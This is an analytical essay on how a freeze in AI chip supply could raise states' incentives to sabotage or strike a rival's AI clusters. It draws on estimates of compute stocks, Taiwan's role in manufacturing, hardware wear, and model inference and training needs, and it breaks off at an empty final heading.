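# Why frozen chip supply could make a rival's existing AI clusters a target for sabotage or strikes

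## What would it mean for the supply of AI chips to freeze?

Advanced AI systems run on specialized chips, most of which come from a small number of factories in East Asia. Demand has exceeded supply for several years, and the United States has used export controls to limit what China can buy. A freeze is a hypothetical situation in which almost nobody, or one particular country, can obtain new chips. While the factories keep shipping, the owner of a destroyed data center can buy new machines. In a freeze it could not, which matters to strategists because a state could then, in principle, improve its position by destroying some of a rival's chips. Whether that reasoning holds depends first on what form a freeze would take and how it could come about.

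### The machines

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon and Huawei also design their own. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organization Epoch AI, does this by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

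An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips linked by fast networks so that they can work on one task. It may fill one data center or several. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 xAI had one with 200,000, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The largest single data center had the computing capacity of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this record doubles every seven months.

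Training produces a model. A cluster processes very large amounts of data, often for weeks or months, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Both need accelerators, and most accelerators can do either.

Training produces a model's weights, a file of numbers that the owner can copy and store anywhere. An attacker who destroys a cluster therefore doesn't destroy the model if a copy of its weights survives elsewhere, but the owner has fewer machines to run it on.

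### Stock and flow

A state or company's installed compute is the stock of AI accelerators it already has running, and the accelerators that arrive each year are a flow. For most heavy equipment, the stock is far larger than the flow. A country's power stations, for example, took decades to build, and one year's additions hardly change the total. Most AI chip capacity, by contrast, is recent. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that all the AI chips ever sold had 2.6 times as much raw capacity in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, so about three fifths of that capacity had arrived in the previous twelve months. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips never wore out.

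The capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The largest data center in the world was due to reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s that July.

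For this reason, a state's or company's position normally depends on what it can keep buying. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had stopped buying at the end of 2023, it would have had about 6% of that later amount. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so any holder whose stock stayed the same that year lost two thirds of its share of the total.

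New chips can quickly change a side's compute share, meaning its installed compute divided by the total that both rivals hold. Suppose side A has 80 units and side B has 20, so A's share is 80%. At the mid-2026 growth rate, the two together would add 160 units in a year. If they split those equally, A would have 160 units and B 100, and A's share would fall to 62%. If no new chips arrived, A's share would stay at 80% until machines wore out or somebody destroyed them.

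### How much there is, and who has it

Published estimates of the world's stock of AI chips in 2026 are close. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents in its yearly AI Index. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives 20.2 million as of March 31. Estimates of this sort start from chipmakers' revenues and shipments rather than a count of machines, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI could trace only 5.2 million of the 20.2 million to operating data centers in its own dataset. Its sales figures include chips still waiting for installation and don't subtract retired chips.

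The H100-equivalent is also a crude unit. By Li's measure of inference capacity, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw operations grew by a factor of 2.6. A Russian summary of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the raw operations. In a test on one real model, the newest of these chips reached about half the predicted throughput, so Li's measure is also uncertain. Still, two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a good deal in how much work they can do, and the newer one will usually do more.

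Most of the stock is in the United States. Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up there, about 10% in China (including chips that China makes itself) and about 18% elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Between the two rivals alone, the American share is about 88%. The American share of new compute has also grown, from 60–63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays the same data.

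China's total compute is much harder to estimate than America's. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all its compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million by adding legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and machines that Chinese firms use remotely. A separate estimate, based on the compute needed to train and serve China's models, gave nearly the same figure, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of the 4.6 million is foreign cloud capacity that Chinese customers rent.

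A country's compute can be counted by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them, and the totals differ. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and part of it is outside the United States. A Chinese developer benefits from accelerators it rents in a third country, but the Chinese government cannot prevent the provider from switching them off. Location is the natural measure for judging what could be attacked, while use may be a better measure of who is ahead. Of the three measures, Chinese use is the hardest for outsiders to observe.

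### What could stop the flow

A finished accelerator needs a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the logic chip to feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats logic, memory and packaging as separate constraints because extra supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. All three were already under strain in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

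Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and one company there, TSMC, takes 70% of the revenue of all contract chipmakers, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. TSMC's customers include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Dependence on Taiwan is greater for AI chips than the 62% suggests. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes most of the chips in American AI data centers. Much of the world's advanced packaging capacity is also in Taiwan.

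If a war, a blockade or a deliberate attack on the factories cut off Taiwan's chip supply, some production would continue elsewhere. Samsung makes leading-edge logic chips in South Korea, and Intel makes them in the United States. TSMC also runs a plant in Arizona, but it is a small part of the company's capacity. Nvidia could not quickly move its orders to Samsung or Intel, because a design made for one company's production line needs long rework before another company can manufacture it.

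China would still have its own chipmakers, the most important of which for AI is Huawei. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that a war would cut everyone off from Taiwanese chips but disrupt Chinese chipmaking less, because an enemy would find it hard to stop Chinese production without bombing the plants. It also argues that China probably wouldn't gain much by capturing TSMC, since one side or the other would probably wreck the factories and the engineers might not cooperate. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, but that estimate traces chips of all kinds through the whole economy, while the essay is about who could keep making chips. China could therefore suffer more economic damage than the United States and still keep a larger share of its AI chip supply.

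Even so, that supply is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The world added about 12 million H100-equivalents in the year to spring 2026, and if Nvidia made 60% of them, 4% of Nvidia's output would be about 300,000. Shipments are growing, so the figure for all of 2026 may be twice that. China would then be adding between a tenth and a quarter a year to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates it has, if it had enough memory for the chips.

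Recovery time would depend on whether the factories survived. After a blockade that left them intact, new chips would appear some months after power and materials returned, since a wafer spends roughly three months in a leading-edge plant before packaging. Rebuilding destroyed factories would take years. TSMC took about four and a half years, from May 2020 to the end of 2024, to go from announcing its first Arizona plant to volume production there, in peacetime and with its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers to draw on. Replacing many plants at once would probably take longer, because every builder would depend on the same few toolmakers.

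**Memory.** Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron. Losing South Korean output would halt most accelerator production even if Taiwan were untouched. A milder shortage is more likely, and the market has already experienced one. Large manufacturers have switched production lines to memory for AI servers, which has raised the price of ordinary computer memory and let the Chinese firms CXMT and YMTC gain market share, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. As that episode shows, the quickest remedy is to convert existing lines, which leaves less memory for phones and laptops. New plants usually take two years or more to open.

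In a memory shortage, Micron could go on supplying American firms, and the largest buyers could outbid the rest. Chinese chipmakers are in a weaker position, because a lack of high-bandwidth memory is already the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output would fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Much of that relative decline would come from Nvidia's growth, so Huawei's own production would not necessarily collapse.

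Under sanctions, the factories keep running but one buyer loses access to their chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Russia also has no legal supply. Other states keep buying, so the world stock keeps growing while the sanctioned state relies on domestic output and whatever imports still get through.

China still gets many advanced AI chips despite American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. According to Epoch AI, American rules also generally allow Chinese customers to rent accelerators abroad, subject to sanctions checks. Since January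 2026, the US government has been willing to consider license applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, on conditions. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, five years after the controls began.

A freeze caused by sanctions lasts until governments lift them or the target country can make enough chips itself. On Epoch AI's projections for Huawei, China will not be able to do that before 2028.

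### Global freeze, one-sided freeze, shortage

In a global freeze, almost no new accelerators reach anyone. In a one-sided freeze, one state cannot get them but its rival can. In a shortage, chips still reach everyone, but in smaller numbers or at higher prices than buyers would like. The market was already in shortage by this definition in 2026. Many shocks would cause only a shortage. For example, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction but probably would not derail the growth of compute.

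A global freeze differs from a shortage in degree, which can be gauged by the year's new chips as a percentage of the stock at the start of the year. In the year to mid-2026 the figure was 160%. If the world then lost AI chips in proportion to Taiwan's 62% share of advanced logic, the next year's flow would be 38% of the previous year's and would still add 23% to the stock. That is a severe shortage, but a side that lost a cluster could hope to rebuild it. If only a tenth of the flow survived, which is closer to the real dependence of AI chips on Taiwan, new chips would add only about 6%. At that rate, whether the stock grew would depend on how long the hardware lasts. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, but that the exact figure is disputed. If a sixth of the stock wore out each year, the stock would shrink even without any attack.

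A one-sided freeze changes each side's share of compute. Suppose sides A and B again have 80 and 20 units. If B's supply stops and A's stock grows to 2.6 times its size in a year, A ends with 208 units to B's 20, and its share rises from 80% to 91%. With no new supply, B would find a lost cluster hard to replace. A could replace one, though it would be expensive.

No plausible event would cause a total freeze, in which no one receives new AI chips. Chips already in factories and warehouses would keep arriving for months after production stopped. Plants outside Taiwan would keep producing chips, as would Huawei, at least until it ran out of memory chips. Owners could also sell or move their accelerators, so each country's stock could change even if the world's stock were fixed. Losing Taiwan's factories would come closest to a total freeze, but the effect would probably be uneven, with a small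 flow of chips continuing on each side.

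## Why would a lost cluster count for more if it could not be replaced?

The argument that a freeze would make clusters targets has four steps:

1. A state's position in AI depends on how much compute it has compared with its rival.
2. In a freeze, a state cannot replace the accelerators it loses.
3. A loss therefore lasts at least as long as the freeze.
4. Destroying a rival's accelerators therefore brings a longer advantage than it would in normal times, and is worth more to the attacker.

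This counts only the attacker's gain. The costs, above all retaliation against its own clusters, could cancel it.

### An illustrative example

Suppose state A has 100 units of compute and state B has 50, so A leads by 2 to 1. Both stocks triple every year, as the world's did in 2025. An attack destroys 40 of A's units, leaving it with 60. A's lead falls to 1.2 to 1, and its share of their combined compute falls from 67% to 55%.

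If chips are still on sale and the attack doesn't change either side's purchases, A buys 200 units over the next year and B buys 100. A then has 260 units and B has 150, a ratio of 1.73 to 1. After two years A has 860 and B has 450, a ratio of 1.91 to 1. In a freeze neither side buys chips, and the ratio stays at 1.2 to 1.

A formula gives A's shortfall at any date, as a fraction of what it would have had without the attack:

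f·e^(−rt)

Here f is the fraction of A's stock that the attack destroyed, r is the growth rate and t is the time in years. In the example f is 0.4, and tripling every year means r is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The shortfall is 40% on the day of the attack, 13% after one year and 4% after two, halving every seven and a half months. When r is zero, the shortfall stays at f.

The partial freezes in the previous section, where new chips would add about 23% or 6% to the stock in a year, fall between tripling and a total freeze. The table shows what happens to A's lead if those percentages hold every year and no machines wear out.

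| New chips per year, as a share of the stock | A's lead after one year | A's lead after two years | Time for the shortfall to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% (tripling) | 1.73 to 1 | 1.91 to 1 | 7.5 months |
| 23% | 1.35 to 1 | 1.47 to 1 | 3.3 years |
| 6% | 1.25 to 1 | 1.29 to 1 | 12 years |
| None | 1.20 to 1 | 1.20 to 1 | Never |

The argument therefore doesn't need a total freeze. A severe shortage would stretch A's recovery from months to years.

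The incentive also depends on how long the freeze lasts. If B values an advantage in proportion to its size and duration, the attack in the example is worth about five and a half times as much in a five-year freeze as over five years of tripling.

The weakest assumption here is that A would still buy all the chips it had planned to. AI companies pay for new chips partly out of what they earn with the old ones, and a company that had lost 40% of its machines would earn less. If A could only triple what it had left, it would have 180 units after a year against B's 150, so its lead would stay at 1.2 to 1 even without a freeze. A rich state could instead outbid other buyers to recover faster. The gap between normal times and a freeze could therefore be smaller or larger than the example suggests.

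### When the ratio matters and when the amount does

A loses 40 units in the attack whether or not there is a freeze. A year later, it has 260 units instead of 300 without a freeze, or 60 instead of 100 with one. The 40 lost units would have done the same amount of work in either case. B has as many machines as it would have had without the attack. It gains only because A is weaker, so the argument assumes that relative position matters.

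That premise is most plausible when both states are racing to develop the same capability, or when one side's systems are attacking networks that the other side's systems defend. In either case, the outcome depends on how much computing power each side can use compared with the other.

Diminishing returns can also make the loss heavier for A in a freeze, even without a rival. If each doubling of compute brings about the same benefit, losing 40 units sets A back about three quarters of a doubling when it is frozen at 100 units, but a fifth of one when it would otherwise have grown to 300. But B has no reason to inflict that loss unless it benefits from a weaker A.

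For many other uses, a state needs a certain amount of compute, regardless of how much its rival has. A ministry that translates documents with a language model, for example, needs enough machines for its documents. That amount can be small. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster built from 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2018. The system cost $32,000 in 2024, about the price of one new H100. On one test workload, it ran a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model at about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) per second, or 130 million a day. Eight of Nvidia's recent B200 chips were about 25 times as fast, but they cost $600,000. A 70-billion-parameter Llama is far from the strongest model of 2026, so the result is little evidence about the most demanding uses. But it shows that a state could lose most of its compute and still do a good deal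 of routine work.

Training is less clear-cut. A run that takes three months on 100 units would take five months on 60, if the software scaled perfectly. The loss would delay the model, not prevent it, and the delay matters mainly if somebody else might build a comparable model first.

States also have compute they could move to more important work. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-resourced AI developers probably had less than half of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran services such as advertising and video recommendations, or served smaller developers. If A used 45 of its 100 units for work it considered vital, it could lose any 40 and still do all of that work, provided the government could commandeer the other machines and they suited the task. B could commandeer its machines too, so in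 an all-out contest the ratio would still be 1.2 to 1. In a more limited contest, much of the damage would fall on commercial services.

### Ways around the freeze

The second premise, that a state can't replace what it loses, is also too strong, because an owner can recover some capacity even without new chips.

**Repair and salvage.** An attack may leave some accelerators intact in a damaged building. If A could recover 15 of its 40 lost units, its lead would be 1.5 to 1. An owner could also use the surviving parts of a wrecked server to keep several others running. In the year that Cao and colleagues ran their cluster, eight failures required a new part. Five of those parts were ordinary processors, two were network cards and only one was a GPU.

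**Spare machines.** Large clusters need spare machines because some are always out of service. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over two and a half years and projected that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures. An owner could use its spares to hide a loss from its users for a time. But the spares were already part of A's 100 units, so using them doesn't improve the ratio.

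Data centers usually replace GPUs after about three years, and many of the old ones still work. Cao and colleagues found that the price of a V100 had fallen from $10,000 to $60 by March 2026. In a freeze, owners would presumably put such chips back to work, but they wouldn't add much, because most of the world's computing capacity is less than two years old. Old chips are also expensive to run, because they use more electricity. On a 70-billion-parameter model, V100s used about thirty times as much per token as H100s.

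**Smuggling and purchases abroad.** In a global freeze, smuggling only moves existing chips around, but a small transfer can matter a great deal. If smugglers took five of A's remaining 60 units to B after the attack, each side would have 55. A could also buy or rent chips from third countries, which have received about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, or about 33 units on the scale of the example. Even if A got all of them, it would still have fewer than before the attack, and B would be bidding too. In a one-sided freeze, smugglers do bring in extra chips, which can make up a large part of a small stock like China's.

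Older factories that can't make the latest chips could make earlier designs. The H100, which TSMC makes with a much newer process than the V100, does about eight times as much arithmetic on the same area of silicon. A factory limited to the V100's process would therefore need roughly eight times as much silicon to match it, though a modern design would narrow the gap. The A100, from the generation between them, does about a third as much arithmetic as the H100. All three chips need high-bandwidth memory, which might also be scarce.

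An owner can also get more training out of the same machines with better software. Conventional training software stops the whole cluster when one GPU fails. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports from work at Meta that, on about 100,000 GPUs, a failure stops training every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10 minutes, so the machines spend only 44% of their time training. The paper's new method divides the cluster into groups, so the rest keep training when one stops, which raises the figure to 80%. At those rates, 60 units with the new software would do slightly more training than 100 units with the old. But the method is public, so B could use it too. B would gain less if its clusters were smaller, because a 32,000-GPU job at Meta was already spending 95–97% of its time training.

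Of these options, salvage and foreign purchases help A most, because they can restore part of its lead as well as part of its capacity. Improvements that both sides can copy let each do more work but leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

### How quickly the machines wear out

A freeze also exposes both stocks to wear. Published estimates of how long AI chips last differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

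Many failures only interrupt work, which resumes after a restart. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Treating each failure they report at 100,000 GPUs as a dead chip would overstate the loss, at 29% of the cluster's chips a year. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same chips from those that require a reset, a repair or a replacement. Of the 58 incidents that Cao and colleagues recorded, 50 needed only a reset. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes an annual failure rate of 9% to a Meta study of its Llama model, but that rate may also count interruptions rather than chips lost for good.

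Owners also retire chips that still work, because better ones are available. Epoch AI found that, among the five chip designs since the V100 that had dropped out of use for the largest training runs, the median lasted 3.9 years from its release. Investors disagree about how long chips stay useful. Fortune (2025) reports that Michael Burry accuses large technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. In a freeze there would be few better chips to buy, so how long the machines physically last would matter much more than their market value.

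There is less evidence on how long the chips physically last. A popular claim is that AI chips last "three years at the most" under heavy use. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces this claim to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google employee. He counters with Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and a claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the operators of France's Jean Zay supercomputer run their GPUs intensively for five to six years, then use them for lighter work for several more.

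The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, but analysts draw very different failure rates from it. In the data that *SSH-Net* (2026) uses, 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, or 22%, failed at least once in one of two ways over nearly seven years. That is under 4% a year if every GPU ran throughout, and more if some were installed later. Goedecke points out that over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled position survived for three years. Yet *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average life of 2.8 years from Titan and assumes that 30% of compute wears out each year. The difference may arise because the 2.8-year average covers only the GPUs that failed, which would make it too short.

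Today's chips may be less durable than Titan's. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, possibly because they have more memory. IBM found that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). In a freeze, the vendor might have no parts. Owners could slow the decline by running chips at lower clock speeds, a measure *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) suggests for unreliable machines, but the chips would do less work. Permanent losses of 2% to 9% a year seem plausible, and 30% looks like a high estimate.

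If both sides' chips wear out at the same rate, their stocks shrink but the ratio between them stays the same. If A has 60 units and B has 50 after the attack, five years of losses leave them with 54 and 45 at 2% a year, 37 and 31 at 9%, and 10 and 8 at 30%. A's lead is 1.2 to 1 in every case. B's absolute loss from the attack does shrink over time, since the 40 destroyed units would have been wearing out too. At 30% a year, fewer than seven of them would still have been working after five years.

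The ratio changes if one side's machines wear out faster, which could happen because they run hotter, work harder, belong to a less reliable generation or lack the manufacturer's support. A might run its remaining machines harder to make up for the lost ones. If A then lost 9% a year and B lost 2%, B would catch up in about two and a half years. Without the attack, it would have taken more than nine. If B instead lost 9% a year, perhaps because its machines were smuggled and nobody would service them, and A lost 2%, A would regain its 2 to 1 lead in about seven years without buying any chips.

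Wear also means that r in the formula is the rate at which new chips arrive relative to the stock, which equals the growth rate only when nothing wears out. Suppose a sixth of all machines wear out each year and the surviving factories make just enough chips to replace them. Without an attack, A would stay at 100 units and B at 50. After the attack, A has 60. The next year it loses 10 to wear and, if it still receives the 17 it would have bought anyway, ends with 67. A year later it has 72, and its lead is back to 1.44 to 1. A recovers even though the total stock would not have grown without the attack.

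## Do trained models matter more than the machines that run them?

The case for attacking clusters depends on the side with more machines being ahead. A skeptic would reply that an AI lead consists mostly of better models, and that copies of a model can outlast the cluster that runs it. If so, judging by compute shares alone would greatly overstate the harm of losing a cluster. The strength of this objection depends on what a state wants its models to do and how good its rival's models are.

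### Copying a model

Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy them in about 13 minutes. Developers often run models in a more compact form. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes half a byte per parameter, which would cut the file to about 500 gigabytes and the copying time to about seven minutes.

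An owner who keeps copies of a trained model in three cities loses it only if an attacker destroys every copy, including any stored offline. The owner can protect training code in the same way. Customers' records are more vulnerable if they exist in only one data center. So is a half-trained model, because the newest version may exist only on the cluster that is training it. Developers save their progress at intervals. These saved states are several times as large as the finished weights, but an owner who sends one to another site every few hours would lose only a few hours of training. The owner would then need other machines to continue training.

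Each extra copy of a trained model gives thieves another place to look. A developer can slow thieves by limiting how fast data can leave a cluster. At 10 million bits a second, a one-terabyte file would take about nine days to get out. The limit would also slow the developer's backups, unless the developer made them another way, such as by carrying drives by hand.

### Running a model on fewer machines

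A trained model needs chips to run, but a few are enough to start. Each of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 186 gigabytes of fast memory, so three can hold Kimi K2.6 in its compact form, with little room left for working data. A state would have to lose almost all its AI chips before it could no longer run its best model at all.

How much work a model can do depends on the machines that run it. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 35 tokens a second per request, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable, the rack can handle roughly 11,000 requests at once.

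In the previous section, state A had 100 units of compute and state B had 50. If each unit is 100 of these racks, A has 10,000 racks, about a fifth of all the GB200 and newer GB300 racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Suppose both states run the same model and B destroys 40% of A's machines.

| | Racks | Tokens per second | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before the attack | 10,000 | 4 billion | 114 million |
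| A after the attack | 6,000 | 2.4 billion | 69 million |
| B | 5,000 | 2 billion | 57 million |

A still has its model, and each answer is as good as before, but it can produce only 60% as many.

Long inputs use up capacity much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the same hardware produces about a fortieth as many output tokens when each request has 128,000 tokens of input, which is typical of an AI agent working through a large program. With inputs that long, A's 6,000 racks could handle fewer than 2 million requests at once.

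Even so, a large organization needs few machines. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If Kimi K2.6 did that work with 25,000-token inputs and evenly spaced requests, about eight racks would be enough. Peak hours and larger models would raise the number, perhaps several times, but it would still be a tiny part of A's 6,000 racks.

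Worldwide demand for AI output may exceed what the available chips can supply. Epoch AI's proxies for that demand range from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can produce between 500 million and 20 billion, depending on the length of the inputs, and that this capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove a shortage, but AI companies report one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors in 2026 that its customers had consistently wanted more than its compute could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending isn't buying enough compute to meet the industry's full demand. The number of machines already limits what such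 companies can do with a good model.

### Research needs the machines too

AI developers use only part of their compute to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic's own use of Claude is also inference, so these figures don't cleanly separate building models from running them.

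The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of a company's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final run's share of the computation actually performed is probably higher than its share of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments.

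A developer that has finished a model can therefore lose its machines and keep the model, but it can no longer search for the next one. The loss can also fall heavily on one activity. Suppose A's 100 units belong to a single developer that divides them evenly between users and research. If it loses 40 and maintains its service, research falls from 50 units to 10. If it protects research instead, it can serve only a fifth as many users.

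Research could come to depend even more on the machines if AI systems did more of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month in late 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus as making automated AI research its core business plan. Anthropic doesn't claim to have achieved this, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI can't yet improve itself in this way. If it could, A's chips would determine both how many AI researchers A had and how many experiments they could run, so losing 40% of the chips would cut both by 40%. Human researchers would still be there after an attack, though they would have fewer machines to work with.

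### More thinking per answer

Developers can also use chips to make each answer better. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, which takes more computing time. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, which reasons this way, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't, within two days of each other. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, o3 has 147 points and GPT-4.1 has 138. The difference is somewhat larger than the 8 points that, according to Epoch AI, separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which came out eight months after it. But o3 and GPT-4.1 were also trained differently, so reasoning at run time accounts for only some of the difference.

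Further compute seems to add less. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more compute on each answer. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the Pro version scores between 0.5 and 1.6 points higher than the standard one, well within the index's margin of error. The index may understate the benefit, because it pools results from different levels of reasoning effort into one score for each model.

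If these figures are a fair guide, A wouldn't have to accept much worse answers after losing 40% of its chips. It could cut back on the most compute-intensive reasoning or reserve it for the most important questions. An attack would reduce the number of hard problems A can work on at once more than its ability to solve any one of them. The exception is problems that need an enormous search, such as testing millions of candidate designs, because solving them depends on the amount of computation available.

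### Doing more with the same chips

Better software can make up for lost hardware in inference as well as in training. Normally a chip reads all of a model's weights from memory for each new token, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Speculative decoding reduces this wait by having a small model guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a rack's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. A would need a gain of 1.67 for its 60 surviving units to do the work of 100. But most large providers probably use speculative decoding already, so A would need a new improvement of similar size.

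Estimates of how quickly such improvements arrive differ widely. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a lower minimum, a fall of more than tenfold in the two years to March 2025. Both estimates are based on cost or price, so they include gains from newer chips, and companies can also cut prices by accepting lower profits. A freeze would end most of the contribution from new chips, leaving the gains from smaller models and better software, which these figures don't isolate.

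Even a much slower rate would matter to A. If software alone tripled the work done per chip each year, A would be back to its old output in under six months. If the gain were only 50% a year, recovery would take about fifteen months. But as with the training software in the previous section, public methods would leave A's lead at 1.2 to 1. A would also have fewer machines for the experiments that produce these improvements.

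The computation needed to train a good model has fallen too. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on the index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took less than a quarter as many and scores 141. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores nearly the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi took about a ninetieth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, so the true ratio could be very different.

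Part of the saving comes from following a leader, since a later developer can read what worked or train on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to distill it. Denain and Wu are cautious about how much following saves on research in general, because the evidence is mixed. MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

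A state that had lost most of its clusters could therefore still train a model close to the previous year's best, if someone had already shown how. It would have much more trouble being the first to build a better one.

### Models that anyone can download

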